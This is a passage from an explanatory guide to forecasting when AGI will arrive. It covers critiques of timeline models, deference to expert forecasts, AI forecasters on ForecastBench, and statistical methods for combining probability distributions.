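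If employees always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. But the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is an average from a later survey. If the true uplift in April was 2, the surveys imply a doubling time of 3.5 months, even before any correction for Mythos Preview. A controlled study repeated every six months would reduce the uncertainty more than any refinement of the model, and Kokotajlo asked for one in December 2025.

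### Growth faster than exponential

The model behind the scenario *AI 2027* drew the most detailed criticism. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal objected mainly to its superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then, wherever it started. Fifteen doublings take about 40 months and 25 take about 46, so starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter, which adds about ten doublings, delays the milestone by less than seven months. With ordinary exponential growth, at a constant five months per doubling, the delay would be 50 months. Titotal argued that the group had assumed this curve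 without good reason, that it fitted past data poorly, and that it largely determined the answer.

The scenario's dates weren't based on the model alone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. But the dispute about the curve also matters for the newer model, because Kwa found that the input controlling superexponential growth could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

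The group's defence is that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of every length. The time horizon, as the group understands it, must then become infinite at some date, which an exponential curve never does. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that superhuman AI needs only a long but finite horizon. The reader's reasoning was that a programmer spends perhaps ten years of a career writing software, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks already exceeds anyone.

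Kokotajlo accepted that a forecaster could reasonably use an exponential curve and require a shorter horizon. In December 2025 he calculated that a plain exponential would delay his Automated Coder by about five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months. The argument about infinity shows at most that growth must speed up eventually. That would affect the forecast only if it happened before the Automated Coder arrived, and the argument gives no reason to think it would. The uplift method avoids most of the problem, since it needs only about four more doublings of something people can measure.

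### Bottlenecks outside coding

Faster coding speeds up AI research only until something else runs short. In Kwa's simpler model, if AI automates a share f of the tasks and people do the rest, human labour goes 1 / (1 − f) times as far. At 99% automation, that is a hundredfold gain. But research also needs computing power for experiments, so output grows by a smaller factor, (1 / (1 − f))^α. Kwa's inputs put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, which means the hundredfold gain in labour multiplies research output by about 1.6 to 5.

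Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is still 2032, because he expects computing power to keep growing quickly. Several of his assumptions push the date later, including no superexponential growth and no complete automation. He concluded that any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That conclusion seems too strong for a model that took about 15 hours to make. One of the model's most important inputs is how much more efficient AI must become to go from automating 50% of research to 73%, which he puts at between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. He also says that nobody can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

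Another of the blog's readers thought that the AI Futures Model makes research taste too easy to improve. The reader argued that researchers acquire taste by watching experiments and that it goes out of date as the field changes, so AI can't gain much of it without running many more experiments. Kokotajlo doubted that modelling this would change the results much, and early evidence gives him some support. In unpublished tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. The objection affects the forecast of what happens after the Automated Coder arrives more than the forecast of when it arrives.

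### Allowing for unknown errors

The best evidence of how wrong such models can be comes from the group's own corrections. With Lifland's middle inputs and superexponential growth, the *AI 2027* model put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The model of December 2025 put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project traced the five-year difference to four causes:

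| Correction | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from correcting two clear mistakes in the old model. One was an unintended assumption that algorithms never get harder to improve. The other was a bug in how the model interpolated the speed-up from AI between the present and the milestone. Very little of the five years came from news about AI.

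Lifland had allowed for errors of this kind before anyone found them. One of the older model's methods gave December 2028, but his own median was 2030. In December 2025 he again moved the new model's median later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He made a smaller allowance than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

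In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, instead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

Someone who borrows a date from a model should widen the range on the early side as well as the late side. Projects usually meet unplanned obstacles, and moving a model's dates later makes sense if most of the factors it omits are obstacles. But Cotra's model left out some causes of progress and underestimated others, which made its dates too late.

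## How much weight to give other people's forecasts

Well-informed people will disagree with the date a forecaster works out from trends and models, and with one another. The median dates that people gave in 2026 for some form of very advanced AI range from 2027 to the late 2050s. Part of that spread comes from differing definitions, and part from when the forecasts were made, because AI advanced so much during the year that a forecast from April is already out of date.

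### Who forecasts what

Some of the newest forecasts have the earliest dates. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

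Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, looked at the same evidence in *Quickly, There's No Time* and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought the group had moved in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting.

Company leaders' dates are nearly as early. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI will train a more powerful successor with no human involved.

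Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has a later median forecast than his co-authors. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he gave dates for when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects a further wait before AI actually does even half of those jobs, and gives a 50% chance that this wait will last less than ten years.

Ege Erdil and the median expert on the LEAP panel give much later dates.

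| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI (beats 90th-percentile professionals at most non-physical work) | About 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | About 40% by 2047 |
| Ege Erdil | Before the 2026 results | AGI | Decades away |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
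| Metaculus | October 2026 | "General AI" (a fixed set of tests) | 50% by November 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that trains its own successor | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |

The milestones lower in the table are mostly narrower. An AI could take over AI research and still be unable to run a law firm, though people who expect AI to speed up its own development think it would be able to soon after.

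### Reading LEAP's answer on AGI

The experts' median of 2050, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
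| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8) in the middle column. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also answered 80%, and their conditional median was 2047, so their overall chance by that year is about 40%.

Multiplying medians in this way is approximate, because someone who doubts that AGI will come this century probably also gives a later date for it if it does. We would need the individual answers to know how much this affects the result.

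A median also hides disagreement. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports LEAP's forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040. The top quarter of experts said 50% and the bottom quarter said 10%. A person who defers to "the experts" on such a question is adopting a midpoint that many of them reject.

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before AI solved its first Millennium problem and before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Its shorter-range forecasts have quickly become outdated. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week. If its 80% horizon is a quarter as long, the ratio METR found for earlier models, then it is about ten hours, and AI passed the eight-hour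 mark in 2026.

That doesn't show how far the panel would now move its date for AGI. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, a period of fast progress, the experts who answered both times raised the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 by only a fifth of a level on the ten-level Technological Richter Scale. The superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs by about two-fifths.

### How ten opinions can come from two people

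It helps to separate two kinds of belief before using other people's forecasts. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone. An all-things-considered belief also takes account of what other people think and how reliable they are. For example, someone might get a median of 2030 from METR's trend, learn that most experts say later, and settle on 2036. That person should use 2036 to choose a career, but 2030 is more useful to other forecasters, who can weigh it against the experts' view without counting the experts twice.

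In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quote a date have worked it out for themselves. If so, people treat each other's dates as independent evidence, when all of them may come from the same ten or so people. Clarke expected this to make people too confident, and to make groups of friends converge on a date for no good reason. He launched a survey of whom people defer to, and suggested that anyone who quotes a date should also say where it came from.

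Counting repeated opinions as independent evidence can cause a large error. Suppose a person gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and decides to double those odds for each informed acquaintance who expects it. Ten such acquaintances would raise the chance to 99%. But if eight of them were only repeating what the other two had said, the odds should have doubled only twice, for a chance of 31%.

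One commenter on Clarke's post came across a chain like this in 2018, when more than a dozen people told them that AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, these people said that smart people they trusted thought so, and the opinion traced back to Hassabis. The dozen opinions were therefore worth about as much as one, although AI did reach that level roughly a year later.

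Another commenter warned that people can defer without noticing. A listener may feel convinced purely by a technical argument for an early date, but whoever passed it on chose it and may have left out the replies to it. Clarke answered that accepting an argument because you find it persuasive isn't deference. Both are right, and a listener can check which has happened by trying to name an observation that would refute the argument. A listener who can't has probably just adopted the speaker's opinion.

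Some people also move away from an opinion because of who holds it. A third commenter thought that people worried about AI risk might hear a sceptic such as Gary Marcus and conclude that AGI is nearer than they had believed. An unreliable source is a reason to leave a forecast unchanged, and moving it in the opposite direction makes sense only if the sceptic is wrong more often than chance.

### Deferring or thinking it through

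Most people have good reason to defer heavily to other people's forecasts. They can't judge the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model, and the average of many forecasts has usually been more accurate than most of the individual ones. Someone who spends a weekend on the question and arrives at 2032 has little reason to think that date is more accurate than the forecast of a panel of several hundred people.

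Someone who borrows only a date from a forecast, without the reasoning behind it, can't tell whether the date should change when a new model doubles the best score on some test, and has to wait for the source to publish again. When sources disagree by decades, choosing one also takes some judgement about the arguments. And a copied estimate adds no information to an average, so forecasters as a group learn nothing from people who defer.

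A good compromise is to write down an independent impression first, even a rough one, and then move most of the way towards other people's views. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes his estimates as mostly before deference, that is, before adjusting for other people's views, so readers know how to use them. He is right to say "mostly", since a person who talks to other forecasters every week can't fully remove their influence.

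Forecasters can give weight to other people's views without moving their own median. Alexander doesn't share the view that AI is a normal technology, and his median stays at 2034. But he keeps some probability on dates after 2045, partly because intelligent people who hold that view think such dates are possible.

### Which credentials predict accuracy

Ideally, readers would defer to the people with the best record on long-range AI forecasts, but hardly anyone has such a record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' short-range forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have done well to assume that what the leaders expected in six months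 would take six to 18 months.

Some of the misses were very large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025, in which the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on a test of hard programming problems would be 14%. According to Todd, AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

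This ranking calls for some caution. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result suits his case, although he also reports his own misses. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well during a period when progress sped up, regardless of what they knew. The Forecasting Research Institute's broader 2022 tournament found no overall gap in accuracy between superforecasters and experts.

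Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives two explanations for the superforecasters' trouble with AI. They may have made one big mistake that affected many of their forecasts, because most AI abilities improve together. In that case, their usual skill could return. Or AI may be an unusual subject, in which starting from base rates works worse than trusting a big idea such as scaling laws, which describe how AI improves regularly with more computing power and data. Four years of results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

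Working close to the technology seems to help people forecast what AI will be able to do next year, and a record of good forecasting helps more where change is slow. Neither has a proven link to accuracy in forecasts that look decades ahead.

### What company leaders gain and what they know

Company leaders' need for investors is one reason to distrust their dates. Another is the suspicion, raised by a commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030*, that technology executives always put the great breakthrough the same number of years away. Elon Musk did this with self-driving cars, promising them within about a year nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. The suspicion is easy to check, because the predicted date would get a year later every year. Hassabis has recently moved his date earlier, which doesn't fit the pattern.

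Leaders also see models and data that outsiders don't. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November findings agreed with what the companies had been saying for months. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's estimate was near 2. Here outsiders would have done better to believe the company. But METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so readers can't check an important part of the case.

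Other forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause, and early dates make a pause look more urgent. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, predicts much faster gains within a year or two and argues that developers should probably slow down now, even though he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which might give him a reason to avoid alarming the public. A statement that could cost the speaker's own organisation money deserves more trust than one that helps it raise money, though a sincere speaker can still be wrong.

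### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the US government a forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt examined that forecast in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and his method is useful for any company's prediction.

Greenblatt first worked out what Anthropic was claiming. The company's blog post said it expected such systems by then, but the document it submitted said only that they "could emerge as soon as" those dates. Neither gave a probability, so he assumed 50%. He inferred from the company's descriptions that powerful AI could do virtually all AI research, all the remote work at most individual research companies, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as wrong.

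Next he worked backwards to see what should happen earlier if Anthropic was right. He took the sequence of events in *AI 2027* and compressed it to about 60% of its length:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Nearly 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
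| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Everything that "powerful AI" requires |

Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true. At the time, METR's trend pointed to a 50% horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of full automation. He also expected delays near the end, because an AI that does almost all of a job may still lack a few skills that are hard to train. His own median forecast was that December 2026 would look like the table's row for March.

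So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents completed about 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, which is below even the March row, although Anthropic's may do better. The pace of research suggests that AI is further along. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's progress by that much, which by Greenblatt's conversion would put Anthropic between the rows for September and December. Either the conversion is wrong, METR's estimate is too high, or AI helps research in ways that success rates on separate tasks don't measure.

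Another way to read Anthropic's forecast is to apply Todd's rule of thumb, which multiplies the wait company leaders predict by one to three. Anthropic predicted powerful AI in about two years, so the rule would put its arrival between early 2027 and early 2031. This range is only a rough guide because the rule comes from much shorter forecasts, but it lets readers use the company's forecast as evidence without taking the date literally.

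### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now give a second opinion on almost any question. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and estimated a 7% chance. A rival company's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%.

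The main evidence that such systems forecast well comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that matched superforecasters on this test but did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 harder questions.

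In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time, so the result is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

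Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human scores all came from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers, although they do better in teams. The AI systems answered different, later questions, and a statistical adjustment accounts for the difference in questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company asked for a contest on the same questions at the same time, and said that no leading AI laboratory had accepted its invitation. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

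Good Judgment also asked whether the AI systems were merely copying. Entrants see a recent market price with each market question, and one older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a pure copier would score on these questions:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% every time | 50 |
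| Basic AI models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. None clearly beat it after a correction for testing so many entries at once, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so humans as well as AI systems had trouble improving on them. The basic models lack the search tools of the best systems, but nearly all their apparent skill came from the market, and forecasters have no comparable price to start from for a question such as "AGI by 2050".

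Live contests don't rely on old human scores. But the Metaculus Cup, which an AI won in September 2026, covers only four months, and Hindustan Times notes that its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says such results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. Its writer, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought a year earlier that AI was well behind the best human forecasters and now thinks it is close.

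Even clearly better forecasts over four months would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead. On short questions, a forecaster can look up how often similar events happened recently, assume that most conditions will stay the same, and learn from hundreds of results a year. Over 25 years, conditions change and feedback comes too late to help. Astral Codex Ten suggests that researchers would ideally remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to predict those events, so they could score long-range forecasts without waiting.

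These systems are especially poor at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling an AI to adopt the view of someone with a short timeline doesn't help, because the AI raises its numbers on every AI question without working out what that view implies.

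Alexander also asked the two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, verified by monitoring data centres. People in his movement are working towards such a treaty, and the forecasters gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided the question was probably outside what they are good at, and admitted that he was rejecting their advice the first time it seriously challenged his own view.

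## Combining the estimates into one probability distribution

A base rate, a trend, a model and a panel of experts will usually give four different probabilities of AGI by a given date. Someone who has to act needs a single probability for each date, so the forecaster has to combine the estimates. The method of averaging can change the result by several percentage points, and the weight given to each source often changes it by more.

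### Averaging probabilities or odds

The simplest way to combine probability estimates is to average them, with more weight on any source the forecaster trusts more. Statisticians call this method the linear pool. For example, if three sources give the same event a 50%, a 20% and a 5% chance, the average with equal weights is (50% + 20% + 5%) / 3 = 25%.

The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where an event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p). Here the odds are 1, 0.25 and about 0.053, and the cube root of their product is 0.236. Turning that back into a probability gives 0.236 / 1.236, or about 19%.

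The two methods differ most when one source is nearly certain. If the third source had given 0.1% instead of 5%, the average would have fallen only to 23%, but the geometric mean of odds would have given 6%. The lower figure is a good result if the source has a strong reason to be nearly certain, but a careless source can move the geometric mean almost anywhere with one bad number.

The geometric mean of odds has done slightly better in tests than the average of probabilities. One forecaster compared them on about 850 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, giving more weight to recent predictions. The geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.116, and the average had 0.122. Without the extra weight, the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting improved the scores about twice as much as using the geometric mean did.

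Those were single questions, whereas a timeline is a set of linked probabilities that must add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows that taking the geometric mean of odds can break this rule, and its example also works for dates. Suppose AGI must arrive in exactly one of three periods, and three experts each give 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each period 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives each period a third.

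Rescaling the three numbers makes them add up to 1, but the probability for one period then depends on how the forecaster divided the rest of the timeline. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* therefore defines the method only for a fixed list of alternatives. For a whole timeline, averaging the probabilities is simpler and safer.

### Independent evidence and shared evidence

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which each method produces exactly the right answer. Averaging is right when one of several alternatives is true and nobody knows which. Each estimate's weight is then the probability that its alternative is the true one. A base rate and a trend fit this description fairly well, since either AI's recent progress is a good guide to when AGI will arrive, or AGI is like any other ambitious technology that people have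 pursued for decades.

If two people start from the same prior probability π and then collect independent evidence, averaging understates what they know between them. The correct combined odds are

o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

where o₁ and o₂ are the odds each person gives. Suppose both say 25%. If they started at 10%, each found evidence in favour of the event, and the combined chance is 50%. If they started at 50%, each found evidence against it, and the combined chance is 10%. And if both had simply read the same report, the answer would still be 25%.

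Most evidence on AI timelines is shared between forecasts. METR's time horizons underlie the usual trend line, the views of many people who quote a date, and one of the three methods in the AI Futures Model. Multiplying the odds from these forecasts would count the same measurements several times.

The same problem affects extremizing, which raises the combined odds to a power above 1 to push the probability away from 50%. A power of 1.5 would turn the 19% above into 10%. Tammet and colleagues note that extremizing has improved scores in forecasting tournaments, where each forecaster may know something the others don't. People who forecast AGI from the same few charts have little private information to justify extremizing.

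### Merging four sources

The table below combines four estimates of when AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work. The base rate comes from Davidson's formula, with a 1-in-100 chance on the first trial and one trial for each year since 1956. The other estimates are invented. Each date refers to the end of that year.

| Source | Weight | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
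| Base rate | 10% | 2% | 8% | 17% | 30% |
| Trend | 15% | 30% | 65% | 80% | 88% |
| Model | 15% | 45% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Other people's views | 60% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Combined | | 23% | 53% | 69% | 81% |

The combined median is about 2039, and the chance of no AGI this century is 19%. Other people's views get the largest weight because this forecaster has decided to defer heavily to them. The trend and the model together get 30% of the weight because they rely on much of the same data.

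Weighting every source equally would make the result depend on how many similar sources the forecaster happened to find. With equal weights, these four estimates give 24% by 2030. Adding two more models that also give 45% would raise this to 31%, even if those models used no new evidence. It's better to set a weight for each kind of evidence first and then divide it among the sources of that kind.

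Choosing the weights requires judgement. Epoch AI combined several published timeline models using weights from its staff, and noted that these reflected how much the staff trusted each model rather than their overall view of the date.

### Why averaging widens a forecast

A merged forecast covers everything that any of its sources thought likely, so it is usually wider than they are. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, give the formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread:

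Combined variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here wᵢ is the weight on forecast i, μᵢ is its mean, σᵢ is its standard deviation and μ is the combined mean. The first sum is the weighted average of the forecasts' variances, and the second measures how far apart their means are.

Suppose two forecasters are sure that AGI will come. Their mean dates are 2032 and 2044, each with a standard deviation of four years. With equal weights, the combined variance is 16 + 36 = 52, so the standard deviation is 7.2 years. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the combined one has two peaks.

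A forecaster could instead use a quantile average, which averages the dates at each level of probability, such as the two 10% dates and the two medians. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes this method as sharper than the linear pool and as keeping the shape that the original forecasts share. In this example it gives a single peak at 2038 and a standard deviation of four years, although each of the two forecasters thought 2038 only a third as likely as the year they considered most likely.

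Which result is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* explains that the linear pool treats disagreement as real uncertainty, while the quantile average treats it as sampling error. When a survey's wording moves researchers' answers by decades, some of the spread is probably noise. But Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland disagree about whether rising benchmark scores mean that AI will soon replace workers. One of them is closer to the truth, and there is no particular reason to expect the right date to be halfway between theirs.

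Averaging can also make a forecast too wide. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that a weighted average of two different calibrated distributions is never calibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the average is underconfident, and that it becomes more underconfident as its sources disagree more.

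However, *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that Hora also found the extra width helps when the sources are overconfident. Shandross and colleagues report that simple averages of short-term disease forecasts tend to be too wide. For longer-term predictions of COVID-19, where the models were more overconfident, an average that trims the extremes did best. Long-range forecasts of technology have usually been overconfident too, so a forecaster of AGI has less reason to worry about excess width than a forecaster of next week's flu cases.

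The AI Futures Project takes a weighted average of the distributions from its three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder. When the methods agree, the second sum in the formula is close to zero, so the combined distribution is about as wide as its components but no narrower. The averaging therefore doesn't justify Daniel Kokotajlo's slightly greater confidence after the methods agreed, which was a separate judgement.

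### The long right tail

AGI timelines are skewed to the right partly because factors such as the speed of progress multiply or divide the wait. If the remaining work would take 12 years at today's speed, doubling the speed brings AGI six years earlier, while halving it delays AGI by 12 years. If doubling and halving are equally likely, the distribution therefore has a longer tail on the late side.

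A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows the usual bell shape, captures this. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, use one to forecast the first hard freeze of autumn in Norway. The chance that the event happens within t years (or days) is

F(t) = Φ((ln t − ξ) / τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ξ is the logarithm of the median wait, and τ sets the width.

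In 2026, Toby Ord forecast when AI would bring civilisational change. His median was 2038, 12 years away, and his 80% interval ran from three to 100 years away.

1. The median gives ξ = ln 12.
2. The 10% point of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so τ = (ln 12 − ln 3) / 1.28, or about 1.08.
3. The 90% point lies equally far above the middle on the logarithmic scale. Since three years is a quarter of the median, the 90% point is four times the median, or 48 years.

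The curve closely matches Ord's near-term estimate, giving a 21% chance within five years where he says about one in five. But he puts the 90% point at about 100 years, more than twice as late as the curve does. That leaves a 10% chance of a wait longer than a century, compared with only 2.5% on the curve.

A simple fix is to reserve some probability for "never" and fit the curve to the rest. Reserving about 9% makes the combined forecast match all three of Ord's numbers and raises the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century from 5% under the plain curve to about 12%.

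The set-aside probability covers possibilities that a smooth curve of technical progress doesn't capture, such as a lasting worldwide ban, a war that destroys the chip industry, or a missing idea that nobody finds. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100. The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, so anyone who uses them for an unconditional forecast should put more probability on later dates.

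### Kokotajlo's distribution

Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his probability distribution is wide. Early in 2026 he published a forecast of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was in 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

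| Chance of arrival | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 12 years | 4 years |
| 90%, if log-normal | 48 years | 16 years |
| 90%, as stated | about 100 years | about 25 years |

The two forecasts are for different milestones but have similar shapes. In both, the 10% point is a quarter of the median, and the late tail is heavier than the log-normal curve's. Ord's forecast looks roughly like Kokotajlo's stretched by a factor of three or four.

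No single date describes such a distribution well. Ord translated Kokotajlo's distribution into American presidential terms, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. He thought a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had "no idea when it will happen". Ord admitted that this conclusion understates how informative the forecast is, but thought it less misleading than "four years".

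Newspapers have confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles that compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with later medians and reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. Comparing that date with 2027 made a real delay look about a year longer. The group also warns that running a model once with every input at its median can give a different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

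### Ord's argument for wide timelines

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a wide distribution. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Well-informed people disagree about the date by decades, and the disagreement has lasted.
2. Nobody is in a good position to judge who is right, so a narrow forecast gives too little chance to the people it contradicts.
3. Many of these people have wide distributions themselves.
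4. So a reasonable person's distribution should be wide as well.

Forecasts differ widely. In early 2025 Dario Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. But both camps now expect AI sooner than they used to. Before ChatGPT, 10 to 20 years counted as a short timeline, and many people with long timelines now give dates that close.

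Some of the disagreement may reflect different evidence or effort. A researcher who answers a survey in a few minutes isn't as well placed to judge the question as someone who has studied it for years, and a forecast made in spring 2026 can't take account of that autumn's results. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that you may want another person's opinion only for the evidence behind it. In that case, it's better to keep your own prior and update on that evidence than to average your conclusion with theirs.

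Sharing evidence doesn't always remove the disagreement, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same group and use the same model. According to the AI Futures Project, their median dates for AGI were about three years apart in April 2025 and four years apart in January 2026. When a reader asked in August why they hadn't converged, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

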